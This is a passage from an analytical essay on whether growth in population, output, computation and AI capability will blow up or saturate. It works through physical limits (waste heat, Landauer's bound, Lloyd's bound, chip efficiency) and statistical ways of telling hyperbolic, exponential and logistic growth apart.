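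### Coordinate and essential singularities

Switching to a logarithmic scale can't remove a blow-up, but other changes of measure can. Ord explains this using the distinction in physics between coordinate and essential singularities. The equations that Karl Schwarzschild published in 1916 for a black hole contain an infinity at the event horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing can escape. Physicists later found that a different choice of coordinates removes this infinity, so it is a coordinate singularity. The infinity at the centre is an essential singularity, because no choice of coordinates removes it.

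Ord gives an example from engineering, the mean time between failures. When a machine becomes perfectly reliable, this time becomes infinite, while its success rate only reaches 100%. The time horizon is a similar measure.

Suppose that an AI model makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate of q per hour. Its chance of finishing a t-hour task is then e^(−qt), and its 50% horizon is ln 2/q hours. Let q start at 10% an hour and fall by one percentage point a month.

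| Month | Failure rate per hour | Success on one-hour tasks | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90.5% | 7 hours |
| 5 | 5% | 95.1% | 14 hours |
| 8 | 2% | 98.0% | 35 hours |
| 9 | 1% | 99.0% | 69 hours |
| 9.9 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 693 hours |
| 10 | 0 | 100% | infinite |

The horizon is 69.3/(10 − month) hours, a hyperbola with d = 1 that becomes infinite at month 10, while success on one-hour tasks rises only from 90.5% to 100%. If the failure rate instead halved every few months, the horizon would grow exponentially and never become infinite. In this simple model, growth is hyperbolic if the failure rate falls by a constant amount each month and exponential if it falls by a constant percentage.

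Kwa and colleagues expected something like this eventually. If an AI system had at least a 50% success rate on every task that human experts can do, whatever its length, its 50% horizon would be infinite by definition. The long-run trend would then have to be faster than exponential, with an asymptote when such a system arrived. The system wouldn't need to be perfectly reliable, as it is in the table, because a steady 60% success rate at tasks of every length would be enough.

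An infinite horizon would be remarkable, but Ord notes that it would apply only to the kind of task in METR's collection. The system might still lack creativity or the ability to learn continually from experience. Other systems could also solve harder problems of the same kind with much less computing power. A longer horizon would not necessarily shorten the generation time on which a blow-up in capability depends, because the horizon measures the length of tasks, not the speed of the work.

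## Physical limits on energy, heat and computation

Infinite energy use or infinite computation would violate the laws of physics, though an infinite time horizon would not. We can conclude little about this century from that alone, because a limit far above the present level still allows enormous growth. How high each limit is and how soon growth could reach it are more important.

### Waste heat

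Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, give the figures needed to calculate when this becomes a problem. The world used about 1.8 × 10^5 terawatt-hours in 2022, an average of 2 × 10^13 watts. Sunlight averages 340 watts per square metre over the whole globe, and about 30% of it bounces straight back into space. The Earth therefore absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts, some 5,900 times human energy use. If that use grows by 2.3% a year, it equals absorbed sunlight after

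t = ln(5,900)/ln(1.023) ≈ 380 years

The heat that a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. Doubling the heat therefore multiplies the absolute temperature by 2^(1/4), an increase of 19%, which would take the Earth's average from 15 °C to about 70 °C. The table applies the same rule to other levels of energy use, leaving out any other change in the climate.

| Average warming | Energy use relative to 2022 | Years at 2.3% growth |
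|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | 80-fold | 190 |
| 6 °C | 510-fold | 270 |
| 42 °C | 4,300-fold | 370 |
| 55 °C | 5,900-fold | 380 |
| 85 °C (boiling point) | 10,700-fold | 410 |

Balbi and Lingam treat warming of 6 °C as enough to risk a worldwide collapse of biodiversity, and warming of 42 °C as the point where the planet could start losing its water.

The physicist Tom Murphy made this calculation famous on his blog, Do the Math. In *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist*, he tells an economist that if energy use kept growing by 2.3% a year, the Earth's surface would reach boiling point in about 400 years. People would need the whole output of the Sun after 1,400 years and that of the Milky Way after 2,500. He chose 2.3% because it means a tenfold rise every century. In *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011), he admits that his assumptions are "deeply flawed", but he wants to show that such growth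 cannot continue.

The date depends much more on the growth rate than on the starting level. Murphy started from 12 terawatts, and starting from 20 would bring the date forward by only about 22 years. But Balbi and Lingam's figures for 1800 and 2022 imply average growth of 1.5% a year, which would delay the date to about 570 years from now. They also quote the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko, who in 1969 expected heat from human energy use to become comparable to that from sunlight in less than two hundred years, because energy use was growing faster then. Murphy later acknowledged on Do the Math that American energy use had departed from its earlier exponential growth in recent decades.

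Solar power postpones the problem a little. Most of the sunlight falling on a panel would have warmed the Earth anyway, so the panel adds heat only by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected. If perfect black panels covered the whole planet, they would raise the average temperature by about 27 °C and supply only 340 watts per square metre. Demand growing at 2.3% a year would pass that supply in about 400 years.

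### Output on a fixed energy supply

Murphy's larger claim is that economic growth must end too. In *Can Economic Growth Last?* (Do the Math, 2011), he attributes any growth in output beyond growth in energy use to efficiency gains and "everything else", such as finance and other services. He thinks further efficiency gains are limited, perhaps to one more doubling. The best examples double their efficiency in 35 years, but electric motors are already 90% efficient, and power plants, at about 30%, are improving slowly.

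Murphy argues from prices that the rest of the economy cannot grow for ever either. If output kept growing on a fixed energy supply, energy's share of all spending would shrink towards zero. Somebody could then buy all the energy and bring the economy to a halt, so he concludes that its share must have a floor. Once energy reaches that floor, he says, growth stops and any further rise in nominal output is only inflation.

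The economist Noah Smith accepts the heat limit on his blog Noahpinion but rejects this part. He replies that air is also finite and essential, yet it costs nothing and nobody tries to corner the market. He adds that economists mean decades when they talk about "long-term" growth, and that no serious model depends on what happens in 400 years.

The comparison with air is weak, because there is far more air than anyone uses, while a capped energy supply would be scarce. But Murphy's conclusion doesn't follow even if energy's share has a floor. Suppose output is

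Y = A·E^0.05

where E is energy and A is technology. In this economy, energy always takes 5% of spending. If A doubles while E stays fixed, output doubles, and energy becomes twice as expensive relative to other goods. That is a change in relative prices, not inflation, and people really do have twice as much.

The formula assumes that better technology can always make up for a fixed energy supply, which is more plausible for software and medicine than for steel. Waste heat sets a firm limit on energy use on Earth, but not on output. Murphy concedes in his epilogue that life could perhaps keep improving for thousands of years on fixed energy, though he doubts that it would improve by 2% a year, which is far slower than a blow-up in output would require.

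### The minimum energy for erasing a bit

Murphy remarks that he would be more optimistic if many devices were only 0.01% efficient. Computers are at least that far from their limit. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat:

E = kT ln 2 ≈ 2.9 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. The reason is that the basic laws of physics never turn two different states into the same one. A bit that could have been 0 or 1 is always 0 after erasure, so the difference between the two cases must survive somewhere else, usually in the random motion of nearby molecules. This raises their entropy by at least k ln 2, which at temperature T means kT ln 2 of heat.

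Nvidia's B200, one of the main AI chips of 2025, performs about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers and draws 1,000 watts. Each operation therefore takes about 4.4 × 10^−13 joules. A simple 16-bit multiplier has around 4,800 transistors. If each transistor erased one bit per operation, Landauer's minimum would be about 1.4 × 10^−17 joules, so by this rough measure the chip is about 0.003% efficient.

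Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. Flipping a bit loses none, because a second flip restores it. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer could do every calculation in such reversible steps and in principle release no heat. In practice, it would still have to erase its errors, which releases heat.

### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

Reversible computers would still have a maximum speed. Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, starts from a result in quantum mechanics: a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a clearly different state, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. It can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second. Splitting the work among many processors doesn't help, because each then has less energy and runs more slowly. The most energy that a kilogram of matter can supply is mc²,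 or 9 × 10^16 joules, which gives

2mc²/πħ ≈ 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second

To reach this speed, the computer would have to turn all its mass into energy, and its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. Lloyd calculates that removing the computer's errors could take 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the output of the Sun. For a kilogram of ordinary matter, with one bit on each atomic nucleus, he estimates about 10^40 operations a second. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* lowers his upper bound by a factor of a thousand for parallel computation and a billion for sequential computation. Both corrections are small compared with the gap between his bound and present machines. A B200 performs about 10^19 elementary steps a second, counting 4,800 steps for each of its operations.

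### Ceilings for present technology

Ord points out that an intelligence explosion might stop well below the limits of physics, because silicon chips and neural networks may have much lower limits. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates the efficiency limit for the current type of chip by adding up the energy needed to switch the transistors and charge the wires between them. A transistor needs perhaps 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum to hold a bit reliably, and the wires can use more energy than the transistors.

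Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the limit is 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule, 207 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100 chip from 2022. The B200 is more efficient than the H100, which leaves a possible gain of about 130 times. The estimate is uncertain by roughly a factor of five either way. At the 2.7-year doubling time they cite for the efficiency of graphics chips, the remaining gain would take about 19 years, or between 13 and 25 with that uncertainty. The estimate excludes reversible, optical and other unconventional designs, which could go further.

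Companies can get more computation by building and powering more chips, as well as by improving efficiency. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres had used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 and would use about 945 in 2030. The 2024 figure is about 1/430 of the energy the world uses for all purposes. If data centres used all that energy and ran chips at the estimated efficiency limit, they could do roughly 56,000 times as much computation as they do now. Chip supply would slow such an expansion long before energy ran out, because new factories take years to build.

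Training data may run short sooner. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models of 2025 on about 36 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. Epoch AI had estimated a year earlier that the public internet held about 300 trillion tokens of usable human-written text, about eight times as many. The supply of text isn't a firm limit, because developers can reuse text, generate more or train models on tasks that a computer can check. But Ord notes that much knowledge never appears in writing, and a model may stay weak wherever it cannot get the right data.

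### Expansion at the speed of light

People or machines could also look for resources beyond the Earth. But nothing travels faster than light, so after t years of expansion they can have reached at most a sphere with radius ct and volume

V = (4/3)π(ct)³

If matter is spread evenly, the resources within reach grow at most as the cube of time. After t years, their annual growth rate is 3/t, which is 3% after a century and 0.3% after a thousand years. Expansion at the speed of light could therefore keep up with growth of 2.3% a year for only about 130 years. Murphy's extrapolation would require using all the Milky Way's energy within 2,500 years, which is impossible because the galaxy is some 100,000 light-years across.

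This limit rules out a blow-up in any quantity that needs a minimum amount of matter or energy per unit, and in the long run it rules out exponential growth too. Lloyd's bound caps the computation each kilogram can do, so total computation must eventually grow no faster than t³.

### How long the room would last

The next table converts these gaps into time. One column uses a constant doubling time. The hyperbola has d = 1 and the same first doubling time, so its critical time t_c is two of those doubling times after the start. It reaches F times its starting level when 1/F of the original time to t_c remains.

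| Quantity and ceiling | Possible rise | First doubling | Time at a constant doubling time | t_c of the hyperbola | Hyperbola reaches the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of present chip technology | 130-fold | 2.7 years | 19 years | 5.4 years | 15 days before t_c |
| Data-centre computation with such chips and all present energy | 56,000-fold | 2 years | 32 years | 4 years | 38 minutes before t_c |
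| Human energy use, up to absorbed sunlight | 5,900-fold | 30.5 years | 380 years | 61 years | 4 days before t_c |
| One kilogram of ordinary matter | 10^21-fold | 2 years | 140 years | 4 years | under a trillionth of a second before t_c |
| Lloyd's bound for one kilogram | 5 × 10^31-fold | 2 years | 210 years | 4 years | under a trillionth of a second before t_c |

The two-year doubling time for computation is an assumption, but other values would give the same pattern. With steady doubling, a ceiling a thousand times higher allows 20 more years of growth. With hyperbolic growth, the higher ceiling allows a larger rise but hardly changes the date when growth reaches it. Physical limits therefore rule out the infinity but allow growth to follow the hyperbola until shortly before t_c. With a gradual braking term, as in the capped hyperbola of the first section, the turn would still come close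 to t_c.

The last column also shows that the time needed to build and install equipment would probably stop a hyperbola before physical limits do. Nobody could build or install 56,000 times as much computing equipment on a schedule measured in minutes. If computation can't double in less than a month, a hyperbola with a critical time four years away can't continue once only two months are left. By then computation has risen just 24-fold and is still far below any physical limit.

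If growth remains steadily exponential, the limits of present chips could constrain it by the 2040s, but the fundamental limits on computation would not do so this century. The physical limits also give no reason to expect the peak in progress around now that Modis infers from his milestones.

### Whether intelligence has a maximum

More computation does not always produce more intelligence. Hutter (2012) illustrates this with noughts and crosses in *Can Intelligence Explode?*. A player who never makes a mistake cannot get better at the game by thinking faster. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it would take an impractical amount of computation, so players can keep getting closer without reaching it.

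Hutter, a computer scientist, extends this to intelligence in general, which he defines as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. He and a colleague had earlier turned this definition into a formula that gives an agent a score between 0 and 1. The score is the agent's average expected success over all computable environments, with simpler ones given more weight. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. No real computer can run AIXI, but real systems could approach its score.

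Intelligence can't become infinite on this scale, but a different scale, such as mean time between failures, can add a coordinate singularity, an infinity that comes only from the choice of scale. If a chess program's score I rises steadily to 1, then 1/(1 − I) becomes infinite at the moment the program plays perfectly. Hutter finds the original scale more sensible, because going from 0.998 to 0.999 is a tiny improvement in play even though it doubles 1/(1 − I).

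A maximum score doesn't limit the practical effects of intelligence in the same way. Hutter allows that a tiny advantage near the top might decide which agents survive or hold power, much as a fraction of a second can decide a race. How far machines could surpass people also depends on how close people already are to the maximum. Hutter sees no good reason to think they are close, and he expects that much more intelligent machines are possible. But he can't rule out that people are already nearly as good at achieving their goals as anything could be. In that case, machines with vastly more computing power would be faster than people but not incomprehensibly smarter.

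Hutter also doubts that intelligence could explode on a fixed amount of computing power, even with better algorithms. He gives little argument for this, and the later models of a software explosion assume the opposite. He thinks physics would probably prevent a strict singularity even if computing power grew. But present computers are so far from the physical limits that he thinks turning the whole planet into the best possible computer would come reasonably close to a singularity.

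## What the cases share and what evidence could separate blow-up from saturation

Physical limits prevent any quantity from becoming infinite, but growth has not come close to those limits in any of the nine cases. Where growth fell below its fitted curve, something other than those limits slowed it.

| Quantity | Feedback loop | Fitted form | Critical time or ceiling | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
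| World population | More people have more ideas, which support more people | Hyperbola | 2026 | Growth rate peaked in 1963 |
| World output | Output pays for more people, capital and technology | Hyperbola with random shocks | 2047 | Growth of about 3% a year, while the equation implies about 8% |
| Population, output and share prices together | Capital and technology speed each other up | Power law with shrinking waves | 2052 | Population is far below the curve |
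| City size | Larger cities produce more per person | Power law with resets | Decades to centuries, depending on the city's growth rate | Large cities lost their growth advantage as countries urbanised |
| Historical milestones | Each milestone hastens the next | Hyperbola for the rate | 2027 and 2029 | One new milestone since 1995, by Modis's count |
| American patents | Inventions become parts of later inventions | Hyperbola after 1980 | 2027 | The total grew by less than 40% from 2010 to 2020 instead of doubling |
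| Computing power per dollar | Computers help design computers | Hyperbola or double exponential | No agreed date | Doubling time about the same as in 1985–2000, or a little longer |
| AI software efficiency | AI does AI research | Power law with exponent r | Blow-up only if r is above 1 | Estimates fall on both sides of 1 |
| AI time horizon | None assumed | Logistic | About 3.5 hours | At least 16 hours by May 2026 |

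The feedback loop has clearly broken only for population, where rising wealth stopped leading to more births. The fall in births probably also explains much of the shortfall in world output.

In the other cases, the weak link is suspected but not established. Inventors may stop using old inventions quickly enough to prevent a blow-up, but nobody has measured how quickly they do. In AI research, the most likely weak link is the compute needed for experiments. The computer-design loop has hardly been tested, since people have done most of the work. For cities and milestones, it isn't clear that the loop is strong enough to cause a blow-up, or that it exists at all.

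Saturation can arrive without warning in the growth record, as it did for world population. A logistic curve would have given some warning, because it slows gradually as it nears its ceiling.

### How long the curves stay together

Even a true logistic gives little warning. Let E be the exponential that it follows while it is far below its ceiling K. Dividing one formula by the other gives

x/E = 1 − x/K

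The logistic therefore falls below its exponential by exactly the fraction x/K. At 5% of the ceiling, the gap is only 5%, which ordinary errors in the data easily hide, yet the inflection point is only about four doubling times away. At the inflection point, the exponential is twice as high as the logistic. METR's estimates for individual AI models are uncertain by roughly a factor of two in either direction, so a single measurement could not reveal a logistic before then. Many measurements together can reveal one earlier, but a researcher has to estimate the growth rate k from the same data, and a slightly lower k hides much of the early gap.

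A hyperbola is also hard to tell from an exponential at first. If d = 1 and both curves start at 1 with the same initial growth rate, then after a fraction s of the time to t_c, the hyperbola is at 1/(1 − s) and the exponential is at e^s.

| Fraction of the time to t_c | Hyperbola | Exponential | Hyperbola higher by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fifth | 1.25 | 1.22 | 2% |
| Half | 2.00 | 1.65 | 21% |
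| Four-fifths | 5.00 | 2.23 | 125% |
| Nine-tenths | 10.00 | 2.46 | 307% |

The curves are harder to tell apart than these gaps suggest, because the exponential doesn't have to match the hyperbola at the start. The exponential that best fits the whole first half of the hyperbola is never more than 5% off there. A smaller d makes the curves even harder to distinguish. With d = 0.1, the quantity has to grow nearly eightfold, rather than twofold, before curves matched at the start differ by 21%.

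### The error of a fitted ceiling

Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, used some 35,000 fits to simulated data to test how accurately a logistic fit recovers the ceiling. As a rule of thumb, the error is below 20%, with 90% confidence, if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, restates the result with 95% confidence.

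This error is reasonable for many purposes, but the first half of an S-curve ends at the inflection point, where absolute growth stops speeding up. The rule therefore applies only once that change has happened and no longer needs to be forecast. It also assumes that the growth is logistic.

Modis warns that fitting programs are biased towards low ceilings, especially when the data are noisy. He compensates by making several fits with different weights on the data and keeping the highest ceiling, within reason. His forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low ten years later. This is within the expected error, as he points out, but a forecast with such a wide margin is not a demanding test of the method.

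His forecast for Microsoft did much worse. Modis thought the company's market niche could be about half full in 2007, and he favoured a fit to its cumulative revenue, in which yearly revenue rises and then falls. Microsoft's revenue has grown from $51 billion in the 2007 financial year to $282 billion in 2025, more than a threefold increase after inflation. Modis had allowed for an exception if Microsoft changed so much that it became "a different species", and cloud computing may qualify. But if every new line of business can count as a new species, no amount of growth could refute the ceiling he forecast.

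### Critical times that move

Repeating a fit as new data arrive is more informative than a single fit. On a hyperbola, the time left before t_c is

t_c − t = 1/(d × growth rate)

In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises as the blow-up date t_c approaches, so the predicted date stays the same as new data arrive. In exponential growth, the rate is constant, so a hyperbola fitted to the latest data always puts t_c the same number of years away. The predicted date therefore becomes one year later with each year of new data, and more than a year later if the growth rate is falling.

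Von Foerster and colleagues expected their predicted date of 2026 to stay the same. They put the margin of error around it at 300 years for an estimate made in Charlemagne's time, 110 in Elizabeth I's, 30 in Napoleon's and about ten in 1960. These margins are roughly a quarter of the time that then remained for Charlemagne and Elizabeth, and about a seventh for Napoleon and 1960. If growth had followed one hyperbola throughout, later estimates would have closed in on t_c in much this way, since the same percentage error covers fewer and fewer years.

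Later refits moved the date instead.

| Fit | Earlier critical time | Later critical time | Shift per year of new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population with waves (Johansen and Sornette) | 2034, with data to 1970 | 2062, with data to 1999 | 1.0 years |
| World output (Roodman) | 2031, with data to 2000 | 2047, with data to 2019 | 0.8 years |
| Population, from its growth rate alone | 2006, as of 1963 | 2151, as of 2026 | 2.3 years |

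The last row uses d = 1 and growth rates of 2.3% in 1963 and 0.8% now. A shift of 2.3 years per year is a clear sign of slowing. Johansen and Sornette's date moved about as fast as it would under exponential growth. Roodman's moved nearly as fast, even though his fit includes twelve thousand years of data that cannot change.

Fitted dates can also jump closer. Yakovenko's jumped from 3130 to 2030 when population growth sped up around 1700. A date that stays the same would be good evidence of hyperbolic growth so far, but it would not rule out a ceiling. For example, in the first section's hyperbola with a ceiling of 1,000, the estimated t_c has moved by only about three months by the time x reaches 100.

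### Evidence that carries more weight than a fit

On a plot of growth rate against level, a rate that keeps rising as a power of the level favours blow-up, a flat rate favours an exponential, and a falling rate favours saturation. A rate that rises and then levels off, as it would if loops reached a minimum length, favours neither blow-up nor saturation. Noise makes these patterns hard to distinguish early on. If two measurements one doubling apart each have an error of 10%, the growth rate between them has an error of about 20%, which is far too large to detect the slowdown of a logistic curve at 5% of its ceiling.

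Forecasts made in advance and scored on later data are a stricter test. Roodman's test of his own equation is a good example to follow. If the equation is right, new observations should be spread evenly across the percentiles of its predictions, and the percentile of one observation shouldn't help predict that of the next. The chance that three observations in a row, starting at any given point in the series, fall above the 90th percentile would then be one in a thousand, yet this happened from 1820 to 1913. Data that repeatedly exceed an exponential forecast favour blow-up. Data that repeatedly fall short of a hyperbolic forecast, as world output has done since 1990, count against blow-up, and data that also fall short of an exponential forecast favour saturation.

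Whether the evidence favors blow-up or saturation can depend on whether we check a quantity's level or its growth rate. In 1975, *Science* published James Serrin's article "Is Doomsday on Target?", which Umpleby lists on his website as one of several checks of the 1960 formula. World population was then about 12% above the formula, so a check of the level would have supported the hyperbola, even though the growth rate had been falling for more than a decade.

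Forecasts of saturation need the same scrutiny. The United Nations (2024) expects 700 million fewer people in 2100 than it did ten years earlier, a reduction of 6%. AI time horizons exceeded their forecast logistic ceiling within months. Many of the dated forecasts in these cases have erred in a predictable direction. Hyperbolas for population and output were too high, while logistic ceilings for Nobel laureates, Microsoft and AI were too low. These errors are a good reason to distrust both kinds of extrapolation.

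Measuring loop durations could give an earlier warning. If loops kept getting shorter by a fixed percentage, with no sign of a minimum, that would favour blow-up as long as the gains continued. If loop duration reached a minimum, Ord's theorem would rule out blow-up, however fast capability was doubling. This would not establish saturation, since growth could remain exponential for a long time.

In 1960, this would have been one of the few useful tests, because people already knew roughly how fast humans can reproduce. Loop durations also matter for combinations of inventions. Bellina and colleagues advise against using their fitted constants for long-term predictions, because growth in discrete steps departs further from the continuous curve as t_c approaches.

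Direct evidence about the links in a feedback loop can also appear before growth departs from its trend. By 1945, demographers such as Frank Notestein had described how birth rates fell in industrial countries. Even without the world population curve, this gave reason to doubt that greater wealth would always produce more children.

In AI research, the links to measure are the return to research and how easily researchers can replace compute. A return clearly above 1, together with easy substitution, would favour blow-up. A return below 1, or a shortage of compute that better software couldn't relieve, would favour slower growth. Neither would prove that there is a ceiling, because growth can keep slowing without ever stopping.

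Ord also recommends watching how the returns change over time. A return of 1.2 is much weaker evidence for a blow-up if it was 1.5 the year before. He points out that AI could stop improving because it is close to perfect, or because its growing size and complexity become too hard to manage. In the second case, growth could end far below any theoretical maximum, so the distance to that maximum doesn't tell us how much growth remains.

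### Why no finite record is enough

Even perfect data would leave the question open. Suppose that x has followed dx/dt = 0.02x² exactly, from 1 up to 1,000, and consider three possible continuations:

- The same equation continues to hold, and x becomes infinite in year 50.
- The percentage growth rate stays at the value it has reached, 2,000% a year, and x grows exponentially for ever.
- The growth rate falls to zero at some higher level, and x saturates there.

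All three have identical records up to x = 1,000, so no statistical method can distinguish them. This is the simplest case of Ord's negative result. Ge and colleagues also accept that data on AI time horizons alone cannot rule out either continued exponential growth or a plateau.

Ord still counts returns above 1 over a measured range as some evidence for an explosion, and returns below 1 as some evidence against one. That seems right, since we rarely have reason to expect the growth law to change just beyond the last data point. But the evidence is weakest near the threshold, where a tiny change in the exponent changes the outcome and measures of AI capability are too rough to detect such a small difference.

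Most practical questions can be answered without knowing whether growth would ever become infinite. A government might want to know whether AI research will speed up tenfold within five years, and measurements of the current feedback loop bear directly on that.

### A series of S-curves

Growth may also come as a series of S-curves, each starting as the previous one flattens. Modis describes new products replacing old ones in this way, and finds that a large S-curve can consist of smaller ones. The transitions can be quite smooth, and in his analysis overall growth follows a regular wave if each new curve is about 3% complete when the old one reaches 90%.

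Each technology saturates, but the whole series may or may not. If every S-curve multiplies the total by ten, the outcome depends on how long the curves take.

| Years taken by successive curves | Overall growth |
|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, … | Exponential, tenfold per decade |
| 10, 8, 6.4, … | Blow-up after 50 years |
| 10, 12.5, 15.6, … | Slower than exponential, but without a ceiling |
| Four curves and then no more | Saturation at 10,000 times the starting level |

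If growth were a series of S-curves, the growth rate would repeatedly rise and fall as the level increased, whereas for a single hyperbola or logistic it would rise or fall in a straight line. Measurements would also keep exceeding the ceilings of fitted logistics. The best evidence would be separate measurements of each technology showing that the old ones had flattened while the total kept rising.

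For AI, researchers could test new models with their reasoning switched off. If those scores stopped improving while scores with reasoning kept rising, that would support Ge and colleagues' claim that base models are levelling off. In the simplified case of their theorem, all the sigmoids grow from the start and contribute equally to the growth rate, so growth that looks exponential is slowing down. With five sigmoids, the growth rate loses a fifth of its original value each time one flattens. The faster growth of AI time horizons since 2024 looks more like the arrival of a new technology than a fixed set of technologies levelling off.

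Forecasting such a series requires an estimate of when the next curve will start. Businesses may worry that a competitor will launch a powerful new product. Modis sensibly answers that if competitors launched many such products during the period covered by the data, the trend already includes their effect. The same argument would justify extending the overall trend in AI if the record contained many breakthroughs as large as reasoning, but it contains one or two. The evidence on world output is not much better, since Hanson (2000) predicts a third transition from only two.
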